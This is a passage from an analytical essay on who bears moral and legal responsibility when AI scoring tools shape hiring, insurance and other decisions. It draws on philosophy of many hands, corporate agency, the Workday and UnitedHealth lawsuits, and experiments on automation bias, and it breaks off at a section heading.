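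There may be no correct weights. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) discusses cases in which the reasons do not favour any single course of action. If the case of Ruth and Daniel is one of these, whoever sets the weights makes a choice that another reasonable person could have made differently.

### Systems that only describe

The company could instead buy a system that describes the applicants and leaves the weighing to the recruiter. In one of Zeiser's examples, software classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, and people then decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Limiting the system to description avoids the most obvious problems, but Zeiser argues that descriptions depend on value judgements too. He draws on philosophers of science who have argued since the 1950s that even deciding whether the evidence for a claim is good enough involves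 values.

If the supplier replaces the ranking with a profile of each applicant, someone has to choose the profile's categories. A category called "career gaps" would present two years of caring for a father as an absence from work, whereas "care experience" would present them as something the applicant did.

The profile might also label some people "likely to leave within a year". The model estimates a probability, and the supplier decides how high it must be before the label appears. If wrongly labelling a loyal applicant is as bad as failing to label one who will leave, the threshold should be 50 per cent. If it is three times as bad, the threshold should be 75 per cent, because a 25 per cent chance of the worse mistake then balances a 75 per cent chance of the lesser one. The recruiter sees only the label, so she doesn't know which mistake the supplier thought worse.

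The recruiter is also unlikely to give weight to qualities the profile omits, such as patience with difficult customers. Developers can leave things out unintentionally. Zeiser cites Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial software that classifies gender from faces. The software made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women, largely because its training data was unrepresentative. Correcting this requires further value judgements, for example about which groups the data should represent.

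Zeiser admits that people have always had to rely on descriptions shaped by other people's values. A recruiter who reads a reference depends on what the referee thought worth mentioning. Zeiser thinks machine learning may be worse because developers make such choices at many stages, often by intuition. That seems to be a difference of degree, and he allows that attributability itself probably comes in degrees. But a recruiter can ask a referee what he meant by "independent-minded", while she usually has nobody to ask about a label used in machine learning.

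### Finding the human decision

Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, cites research showing that AI can influence the decisions of the people it supports, sometimes greatly. According to Zeiser, she argues that this can make it hard to identify a purely human decision point. Binns and Veale were unsure which stage of a process contains the decision, but Crompton's difficulty remains even when we know the stage. The recruiter reads the 20 applications in order of their scores. She reads the first generously because she has seen its high score, and the eighteenth with some suspicion. By the time she picks her five, the scores have influenced all her impressions, and she may not be able to tell by how much.

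Colleagues, habits and the order of papers in a pile influence recruiters too, so perhaps no decision was ever purely human in this sense. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, replies to a similar objection that AI is different because it takes over parts of the decision-making itself. She doesn't think this excuses users, who remain free to evaluate the reasons for what they do and can be to blame if they let that ability erode.

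For attributability, it seems more useful to ask how much the scores changed the choice than whether anything influenced it. The company could test this fairly easily by hiding the scores and shuffling the 20 applications for half of its vacancies, then comparing how often recruiters pick the model's top five in each half.

### Making the decision the recruiter's own

Zeiser's first remedy is to let users endorse the system's value judgements, which requires that users can see those judgements. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that users often also need an explanation before they can fairly be blamed. In their example, a human resources manager called Herbert rejects April, a black woman, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert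 has good grounds to trust it. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so they argue that he may be responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

In a fuller version of the case, Herbert has read the top ten applications and put April among his best three, while the system has not. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision is arbitrary whether he follows the system or not. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained recommendations are pointless when the user agrees with them, and undermine his responsibility when he disagrees but his own reasons are inconclusive. The point about agreement seems too strong, because Herbert can reasonably be more confident if two independent assessments match. Their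 point about disagreement is harder to answer. They concede that track records could sometimes show whether to trust the system, but a company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done.

The explanation they want lists the main reasons for the system's output and how strongly each one counted. Suppose the recruiter prefers Daniel but the model ranks Ruth first. If the model scored Daniel's teamwork at 4, the difference is about a fact, which the recruiter can check. If it scored his teamwork at 8 but gave teamwork a weight of only 0.3, the difference is about what matters, which is the kind that concerns Zeiser most. Telling her that Daniel would have come first with more experience might not show her which it is.

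Such explanations are hard to produce, because a real system may use thousands or millions of parameters. Some methods explain a recommendation by building a simpler model that behaves similarly for similar applicants. The recruiter might then endorse weights that the real model doesn't use. Zeiser prefers systems that users can understand from the outset, where possible.

Endorsement may also be too strict a test of whether a value is someone's own. Smith argues that a person who sincerely believes in equality may still find herself treating an applicant's race as a reason not to hire, and that we can rightly demand a justification from her. If so, some judgements are a recruiter's own even though she would reject them on reflection. This doesn't make the model's weights hers, because they need not match anything she takes to be a reason, even unconsciously. But after a year of using lists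 that favour long experience, she may start to see short CVs as weak, and on Smith's view that judgement would be hers.

Understanding the weights is little help to a recruiter who disagrees with them, so Zeiser's second remedy is to let her change them. He prefers systems in which users state or select their priorities over systems that predict those priorities from users' data. If she moves the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, Daniel comes first for a reason she holds. But she could also adjust them until somebody she already liked came first, and two recruiters with different settings would treat the same applicant differently. *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) adds that users may need to consider something the designers did not provide for. For example, route-planning software can allow for drivers' fatigue and preferences, but the person in charge may still have to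 consider something else on the day. The paper also warns that giving users more control increases the risk that they depart from the ethical concerns identified at the start.

The remaining remedy is a system that makes no value judgements, but Zeiser's own discussion of descriptive systems suggests that no such system exists. A descriptive system can still leave more of the weighing to the recruiter, although the company bought the model to avoid doing that work for 1,000 applicants.

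### Applying an employer's values

Recruiters applied other people's values long before they had software. Susan judges on behalf of her company, and if it tells her to put experience first, she will presumably do so even if she disagrees. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* describes a nurse who correctly follows guidelines that may overlook cases like his patient's. If the guidelines do overlook such cases, he has done nothing wrong, and responsibility traces back to whoever wrote them. One could say the same of a recruiter who follows the model, and conclude that the attributability gap has existed for as long as people have worked for employers.

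This is right about rigid rules. A clerk who awarded points from a printed table in 1970 expressed no more of his own judgement than a recruiter who takes the top five candidates. Most instructions leave employees more room for judgement. If the manager tells the recruiter to value teamwork, she has to decide whether captaining a hockey team counts, and she can ask him why teamwork matters so much.

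The best reply is that whoever wrote the clerk's table decided how many points experience was worth and could have defended the number, so the clerk's decisions expressed a judgement that someone had made. The company's model learned its weights from past hires, and perhaps nobody at the company or the supplier ever decided that a career break should count against an applicant. If so, her rejection expresses no one's considered judgement, including the company's.

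This reply supports a narrower claim than Zeiser's. He is concerned with the person who makes the decision, though he leaves open which decisions need to be attributable to that person. Applicants may sometimes be better off if the choice reflects less of the recruiter's character, since research has repeatedly found human decisions flawed and biased, as he acknowledges. It seems more important that someone with authority over hiring has understood the weights and adopted them for reasons she can give. If the head of recruitment did this, the ranking would express her judgement, and the recruiter could apply it like any other policy.

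*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that a record can identify who signed a decision without explaining the grounds they accepted, although it does not expect executives to reconstruct every operation of a model. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) suggests that institutions should select certain decisions and require a person to explain the reasoning behind them, stand by the result, answer objections and see that mistakes are corrected.

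The company would also have to tell the recruiter which judgements it leaves to her. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) points out that keeping a human in the loop does not specify what the human should decide, and proposes naming the exact question that the software cannot settle. The company could ask her to read the application of everyone with a career break and decide whether the break is evidence of how well they would do the job. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants had a career break, this would take her five hours.

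## Responsibility spread over staff, company and supplier

A recruiter who reads every application that shows a career break can take responsibility for that part of the process, but other people also contributed to the rejection of the applicant ranked 400th. The supplier's engineer, the head of recruitment and the recruiter each did something fairly ordinary, and together they rejected an excellent applicant for a bad reason.

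### The problem of many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. In government, so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they contributed and whether ignorance or pressure excuses them. He rejected two common alternatives: blaming whoever is in charge, who may have known nothing about the policy, and blaming everyone equally, which ignores what each person did.

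Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart later gave the problem a stricter definition, quoted in a review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. It arises when we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible. This excludes cases where the culprit is merely hard to find. If the engineer kept quiet despite knowing that the model penalised career breaks, we could reasonably blame the engineer, even if an investigation took months to establish this.

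The book distinguishes five senses of responsibility and describes a version of the problem for each. A company can solve one version and still have another. For example, it may have an insurer who will pay the applicant, but nobody assigned to prevent the same thing from happening next month.

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in 1996 and described three habits that make the problem worse. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs do. All three could easily occur in the hiring case. The supplier might call the bad ranking part of a normal error rate, the recruiter might say the system scored the applicant low, and the licence probably limits the supplier's liability.

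Using a supplier also separates knowledge from authority. The engineer could have changed the weights but didn't know about the cut-off, which the head of recruitment chose without being able to see the weights. If they worked for the same company, a director could order them to share this information. But the engineer's employer may regard the weights as a trade secret, and the head of recruitment may not want to tell a supplier how she uses its product.

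It is also less clear which group we could blame. Van de Poel and his colleagues distinguish organised groups and people acting jointly from what they call occasional collections, which have no common aim but can reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. The company and the supplier have a contract but different aims, since the company wants good staff and the supplier wants sales. Collins, in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, similarly separates diffuse collectives from those that can act as agents, and asks which kinds of responsibility each can bear. If the company and the supplier together are not an agent, we can blame each for its own part, but there may be no larger body to blame for what happened between them.

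### A decision that only one person supports

Responsibility can be hard to place even when everyone is well informed and honest. Suppose the company uses a panel of three to fill a senior post. The panel votes on whether a candidate, Martin, is qualified and on whether he is reliable. The company hires anyone who wins a majority on each question.

| | Qualified? | Reliable? | Would hire him? |
|---|---|---|---|
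| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Martin gets the job, although two of the three members think he shouldn't and he would have lost a direct vote. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, in which two reasonable ways of voting give opposite results.

Martin then turns out to be neither qualified nor reliable, and loses the company a client. Ben can say he thought Martin was unreliable, and Carla can say she thought he was unqualified. Anna did want to hire him, but suppose she had good evidence and was unlucky. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that in some such cases a group is responsible for an outcome even though none of its members is. He calls this the "problem of no hands".

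In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think such conclusions are too quick. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if she chose autonomously, her conduct was a causal factor, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. By a causal factor they mean a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Ben's votes meet this test, because if he had voted against Martin's qualifications, Martin would have failed on that criterion by two to one. Carla's vote on reliability and Anna's votes on both criteria were just as necessary.

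Their third condition doesn't require that the person could have prevented the outcome. They imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither could have saved him, because the other would have fired anyway, but each could have avoided being one of the causes of his death. A recruiter who approves a rejection therefore can't excuse herself by saying the software would have rejected the applicant without her.

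Ben could have avoided contributing by voting no on both questions. But he believed that Martin was qualified, so he would have had to lie, and it seems unreasonable to demand that. If so, Ben's votes do not make him responsible. But Braham and van Hees point out that the answer depends on how much of what happened we consider. A committee member who voted against a decision may share responsibility for it because she agreed to join the committee. Similarly, Ben and Carla may be responsible for accepting a voting rule that could overrule most of the panel, if they had a real chance to object.

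In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) later proved a more general result about responsibility voids, which occur when several people's actions produce an outcome but none of them is responsible for it. In a large class of situations, a procedure in which no single person dictates the result can rule out voids only if it allows responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, Ben might be responsible for the finding that Martin was qualified and Carla for the finding that he was reliable, while neither is responsible for hiring him.

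An organisation that wants to be sure of avoiding voids must therefore either let one person decide or accept fragments. Fragments may be good enough for some purposes. The applicant ranked 400th could learn from the engineer why career breaks counted against her, and from the head of recruitment why nobody read her application. But she would have to combine the two explanations herself, and each of them could honestly say that the other's part caused the harm.

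Suppose instead that the panel votes only on qualifications, and the supplier's model decides whether Martin is reliable. The model gives him a high score, and Anna and Ben vote that he is qualified, so the company hires him. Carla's votes no longer contribute to the result, but Ben's still does, even though he thinks Martin is unreliable. In the original version, someone could have asked Anna and Carla why they considered Martin reliable. Now someone who has never met Martin comes closest to having made that judgement, by choosing the threshold for a high score.

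Using the score also makes it possible to hire someone no panel member would want, which can't happen when the panel votes on both criteria. To win both majorities, Martin needs at least four yes votes from three people, so at least one of them must have voted yes twice. But if the model's score decides whether he is reliable, the company could hire him even if all three members think he is qualified but unreliable.

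In that case, it seems best to start with whoever made the score binding. If the head of recruitment did so without checking how well it predicts reliability, she was careless, and we can blame her for the hire. If the panel could have overruled the score but stayed silent, its members share the blame. But if she tested the score properly, it usually works, and the panel had no power to ignore it, there may be nobody to blame for hiring Martin. We might then ask whether to blame the company.

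### Blaming the company

Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation can itself be morally responsible. Every corporation has what he called an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules about what counts as a corporate decision. When staff follow these rules, their acts become the corporation's act, done for the corporation's reasons. French's account fits automated rejection well. If an applicant is ranked 400th and the company's rules treat a low score as a rejection, then on his view the company rejected her, even though nobody there decided to.

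In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in more detail that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess the options, and has control over which one it takes. The discursive dilemma supports their view that a group can have judgements of its own, because the company judged Martin fit for the job when most of the panel did not. The company also meets their conditions in the case of the rejected applicant. It could have decided against using the model, read a sample of the rejected applications, or changed the cut-off.

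Whether the same reasoning would make an AI system responsible is a separate question. Pettit also gives a practical reason to hold companies responsible. If we blame only individuals, the members of a group have an incentive to organise their work so that no individual is at fault, and then profit from the harm.

Critics fear that blaming the company also shields individuals. For example, the company might pay a fine, with the cost falling on shareholders and perhaps on staff who had nothing to do with the model, while the head of recruitment moves to another job. Some philosophers also doubt that a company is an agent distinct from the people in it. They would rather give people with enough knowledge and authority a duty to redesign the organisation so that it routinely acts well.

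Both sides have a point about incentives, and their positions are compatible. List and Pettit also hold individuals responsible for how they designed the group and for what they did in its name. The company may owe the applicant an apology and compensation, and its directors may still blame the head of recruitment for not checking. In practice, though, an organisation that has apologised and paid may see little need to find out which of its managers was careless.

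### Blaming the supplier

The supplier is also a company, so we can blame it in the same way. A US lawsuit is testing how far the law will hold suppliers liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used recruitment software from Workday. All of them turned him down. He says one rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers for discrimination by race, age and disability.

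Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, rejected that argument as a reason to dismiss the case. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. She held that Workday could be such an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She contrasted this with software that only applies an employer's own criteria.

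In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. These rulings decide only what Mobley may try to prove, and neither found that the software discriminates.

The judge's distinction is also useful outside the law. A supplier whose product is designed to reject people has taken over part of the employer's job and should answer for how it does it. In the hiring case, the supplier has a better defence if it sold a model that only produces scores and the company itself decided to hide everyone below 20th place. That defence is weaker if the supplier knew that most of its customers did this, and weaker still if the software came with the cut-off already switched on. The supplier's responsibility does not excuse the company in any of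 these cases, because the company chose to rely on the supplier.

### Blaming the nearest employee

Often neither company takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system she barely controlled. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

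After the fatal crash of Uber's test car in 2018, for example, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, while the operator in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but she may still have received far more than her share.

A dispute over American health insurance shows how an organisation might create crumple zones on a large scale. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, owned naviHealth, whose algorithm nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing her with millions of earlier patients. A care coordinator then follows the patient's progress and can refer the case for a refusal to pay for a longer stay, which a doctor employed as a medical director has to sign.

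In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that managers had told coordinators to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's estimate. For an estimated stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. According to STAT, employees who departed from the estimates risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth denied using the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the estimate was a guide for families and care providers, and that doctors made those decisions under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

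In the same month, the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota. One of them was Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall. His family paid for his care after the insurer stopped paying. The complaint alleges that patients who appeal win more than nine times in ten, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. We can't infer from the success rate how often the refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if the error rate was high, the low number of appeals helps to explain how it could persist.

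In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith. Those claims depend on documents in which the insurer told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence, without a finding on whether the allegations are true.

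If these claims are true, the two reviewers had the authority to disagree with the algorithm but could not do so without risking their jobs. The doctor's signature would make each refusal look like a medical judgement. A patient who asked who had refused her care would get the doctor's name and would probably never hear of the manager who set the target, although that manager did more than anyone to determine the decision. The reviewers would bear some blame, since a doctor who signs against his own judgement has done something wrong, but most of it would belong to those above them.

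Mistakes with AI agents can follow a similar pattern. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate customer emails. An error in the instructions made the bot send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, so we should treat it with some caution. The employee made the error, but someone else presumably let the bot send thousands of messages without a limit or a trial run.

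### Whom managers would blame

Managers disagree about who should answer for such mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents the fourth annual study of AI in large companies by the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, published on 13 October 2026. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) gives the sample as 1,416 leaders and employees in the United States. According to Entrepreneur, about a quarter of the business leaders would hold the employee using the AI responsible for a serious error, about a quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Only about 10 per cent blamed the supplier, and about as many were unsure.

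So roughly half chose the employee or her immediate manager, the two people closest to the error. The question described no particular case, though, and the right answer depends on the case. An employee who ignored a clear warning deserves more blame than one who used an approved tool as she was trained to. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* relays a more worrying remark from Bloomberg. Jeremy Korst, one of the study's leaders, said that when he asked senior executives who was responsible, their most common answer was that they had never thought about it.

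Other surveys have different results, partly because their questions differ. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports a survey by the tax software company Avalara in which 22 per cent named the supplier, about twice Wharton's share. But Avalara's option included the words "where contractually specified", which makes it much easier to choose. The largest group, 23 per cent, said responsibility was unclear or nobody had it.

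*Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports a survey of 1,001 senior IT executives in the United States by the software company Workato. Three in four expected IT leaders to be blamed if an AI agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who expected the supplier to be blamed. The question was about who would be blamed, not who deserved to be. Yet six in ten said that their IT department had never formally approved most of the agents in use. Workato sells software for controlling agents, so it benefits from such worries. Still, if the answers are roughly right, senior people can be crumple zones too.

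Some companies complicate the matter by listing AI agents as staff. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, in which managers looked for planted errors in documents. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, and others that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Across the whole sample, the label made little difference. But managers whose companies already put AI agents on their organisation charts checked Alex-3's work 16 per cent less intensively and relied more on other people to catch the errors. This result comes from a subgroup, about a quarter of those surveyed, and needs repeating. It suggests that listing AI agents as staff could add to the problem of many hands, because nobody can blame an AI agent for a mistake.

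### Can responsibility run out?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that for some combinations of people and AI agents, no satisfactory division of responsibility exists. They represent responsibility for each type of outcome as shares, which people and AI agents can both hold, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
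- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and acting as they did.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent, each influencing the next. The paper measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be this product for the least autonomous agent in the loop. The paper argues that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can have foreseen the result with a probability above 1 − *a*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is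 less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

For a recruiter working with two AI agents, *n* is 3 and the threshold is two thirds. Suppose the less autonomous agent scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.8 on the other, so *a* is 0.72. Each share of responsibility can then be at most 0.28. The three shares add up to at most 0.84, so at least 16 per cent of the responsibility belongs to no one. According to the authors, better records or more oversight would help only if they made the agents less autonomous.

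This result does not apply to the invented company, because its process runs in one direction, from the model to the recruiter to the manager. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that such arrangements always allow a satisfactory division of responsibility. A loop would arise if a hiring agent watched which applications the recruiter opened and changed her list while she worked. Few companies seem to go that far. Business Wire reports that only 17 per cent of companies in the Wharton study let agents act autonomously. Even Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples, a hospital and a trading firm with invented figures, fall below the threshold until they raise the trading firm's figures. They checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

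The axioms themselves are doubtful, even in cases that don't involve AI. If a drunk driver had a one in 100 chance of killing someone and did so, the foreseeability bound would limit his share of the responsibility to 1 per cent. If nobody else contributed, the other 99 per cent would go unassigned. Hardly anyone would divide the blame that way. The proof that a satisfactory division exists below the threshold excludes such cases by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1.

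Completeness is also questionable, because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. Each of the two snipers seems fully responsible for the death, even though the other also fired. Courts often reason similarly. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover her whole loss from any one of those who caused it. The paper mentions this rule as a precedent for sharing responsibility in other ways, and accepts that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. So the theorem gives a reason not to insist on individual shares, but it doesn't show that organisations with very autonomous agents must leave victims with nobody to hold responsible.

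### Owners, contracts, records and strict liability

The simplest remedy is to name an accountable person in advance. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites Wharton's 2025 study, in which a third of enterprises had no role accountable for AI, and a survey of 2,025 office workers by the software company Asana, in which a third did not know whom to contact about a problem with it. Naming an owner deals with both problems and gives the applicant one person to write to, which they lack when responsibility is fragmented.

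An owner who has no power over an AI system can take the blame for its mistakes but can't prevent them. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that accountability "follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". The article recommends that each owner have the authority to change or suspend the system. For the hiring model, the head of recruitment would be a better owner than the recruiter, provided that she can stop the rejections without asking the finance director. She also needs time to examine the model, which she may not have if the company names her as the owner of 40 systems.

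Contracts can divide responsibility between the company and the supplier. The company could require the supplier to test whether the system penalises career breaks, disclose the results, and pay part of any claim. In return, the supplier could forbid the company to reject applicants on the score alone. Negotiating these terms makes each side think about harms that neither would otherwise see as its responsibility. But a large supplier may refuse to negotiate, and the applicant is not a party to the contract. The two companies could agree that neither owes her anything, and she would have no say unless the law gives her a claim.

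Audit trails record details such as which version of the model produced a score, who saw it, and how long they spent on the file. If UnitedHealth's reviewers almost never departed from the estimates, a good record would show it. Estado de Minas reports that in Workato's survey, more than four in ten executives most wanted to see what agents were doing in their systems, while about three in ten chose a clear definition of who was responsible. The preference makes sense, because it is hard to assign responsibility for something nobody can reconstruct. However, a record that logs a recruiter's every click but not the target her manager set would lead people to blame the wrong person.

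Strict liability requires compensation without proof that anyone was at fault. Nissenbaum recommended it for defective software sold to the public, because producers are best placed to prevent defects and liability would give them a reason to do so. It suits the applicant, who could hardly prove what the engineer should have known. It also partly answers the worry that responsibility gaps make people careless, since companies must pay even when their staff have an excuse.

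Liability has the weakness that it can only cover harm the law recognises. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost chance of a job. A defect would also be hard to define, because the company had to reject 999 people. A rule that made it pay every good applicant it turned down would penalise ordinary hiring. A narrower rule could apply where a model lowers applicants' scores for something irrelevant to the job.

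For a hiring model, the best arrangement is probably to combine that narrower rule with an owner who can switch the model off. If the applicant could claim the full amount from either company, she wouldn't need to work out which was more at fault. The companies could settle that between themselves by contract, and each would have a reason to ask the other about career breaks before the model scored anyone.

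## What people do when they review AI advice or delegate to AI

Owners, signatures and audit trails depend on somebody at the company noticing when the model misjudges an applicant. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject anyone without human review. But if reviewers approve nearly everything the model recommends, their review hardly improves the company's decisions, though it gives the company someone to blame for each rejection.

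Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) also describes the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's good advice after seeing it fail once.

### Reviewers who copied a biased model

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and showed who was paying attention. Each participant chose once without advice and then three times with recommendations from a simulated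 AI system.

Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group by two to one. For well-paid jobs, participants without advice favoured the white candidates 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when the AI always recommended the white candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it always recommended candidates from the other group. The researchers also tested a milder bias that they had measured in real language models. When the AI favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time, participants did so 75 per cent of the time.

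Human review removed some of the most extreme bias. Across well-paid and badly paid jobs, participants' choices were 9 to 15 percentage points less one-sided than the AI's. But they would have chosen far more evenly without AI.

No single choice in this experiment was clearly wrong. The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The bias appears only across many choices, and a reviewer looking at five CVs can't see it. To find it in the hiring case, someone would have to compare how often the model rejects people with and without career breaks. A recruiter who reads applications one at a time, however carefully, could miss the difference.

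Participants were also poor judges of how much the AI influenced them. Some said its recommendations were of low quality, but their choices still shifted strongly towards the candidates it favoured. A recruiter who says she ignores the scores may believe it and still be influenced by them.

The University of Washington announced that bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The result is reported more cautiously in the paper, because none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. The study is also limited because it used paid online participants, CVs written by AI and only male candidates, and no real jobs were at stake. The researchers excluded the 15 per cent of original trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate.

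Expertise only partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 per cent right and the most experienced about 46 per cent. Wrong suggestions were probably more common than in a working clinic, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

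### Staff who resisted faulty scores

Review worked better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a score that estimates the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

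The staff had heard what the caller said, which gave them evidence the software lacked. This probably explains much of their success, though the study could not test it directly. The study covered only one county, and the wrong scores were not randomly assigned. The correct score was also only a prediction, so the study shows that staff resisted faulty advice, but not that they made the right decision about each child. Still, these were real decisions, and a fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score.

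The company's recruiter is in a similar position when she reads the 20 applications on her list, because she can find things in them that the model missed. She has no information of her own to check the scores of the other 980 applicants.

### Checking the work of an AI "employee"

How carefully people check a document can also depend on who they think produced it, as the experiment with the AI team member Alex-3 suggested. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Managers then checked five job descriptions or budgets with planted errors. They had 20 minutes for all five, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. One group was told that an AI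 tool had produced the documents, another that an AI employee had, and a third that a human employee had.

The 16 per cent drop in checking appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. These managers caught roughly 44 per cent of errors with the tool label and 37 per cent with the AI employee label, a fall of 7 percentage points. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

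The same managers asked for additional review 22 percentage points more often. A second reader can help, but if each reader expects the next one to find the mistakes, documents with more sign-offs may be checked less. The managers' oversight also differed from that of managers who thought a person had written the documents, so they weren't simply treating the AI employee as they would a human subordinate.

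Wiles and colleagues call the paper preliminary. If all the managers had taken part in the experiment, the subgroup would have had about 290 people, split among three labels. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not randomly assign managers to companies with AI agents on their charts. Those companies tend to be larger and keener on AI, which might explain why their managers reacted differently.

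Three of the paper's four authors work for the research institute of the consultancy BCG. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary on the firm's website, says managers found 18 per cent fewer errors but doesn't mention that the paper reports such effects only in a subgroup. A company that read only the summary could easily expect too much from changing a label. It might do more good to ask why managers missed over half of the errors even when they thought a tool had done the work.

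### Two hundred files in eight hours

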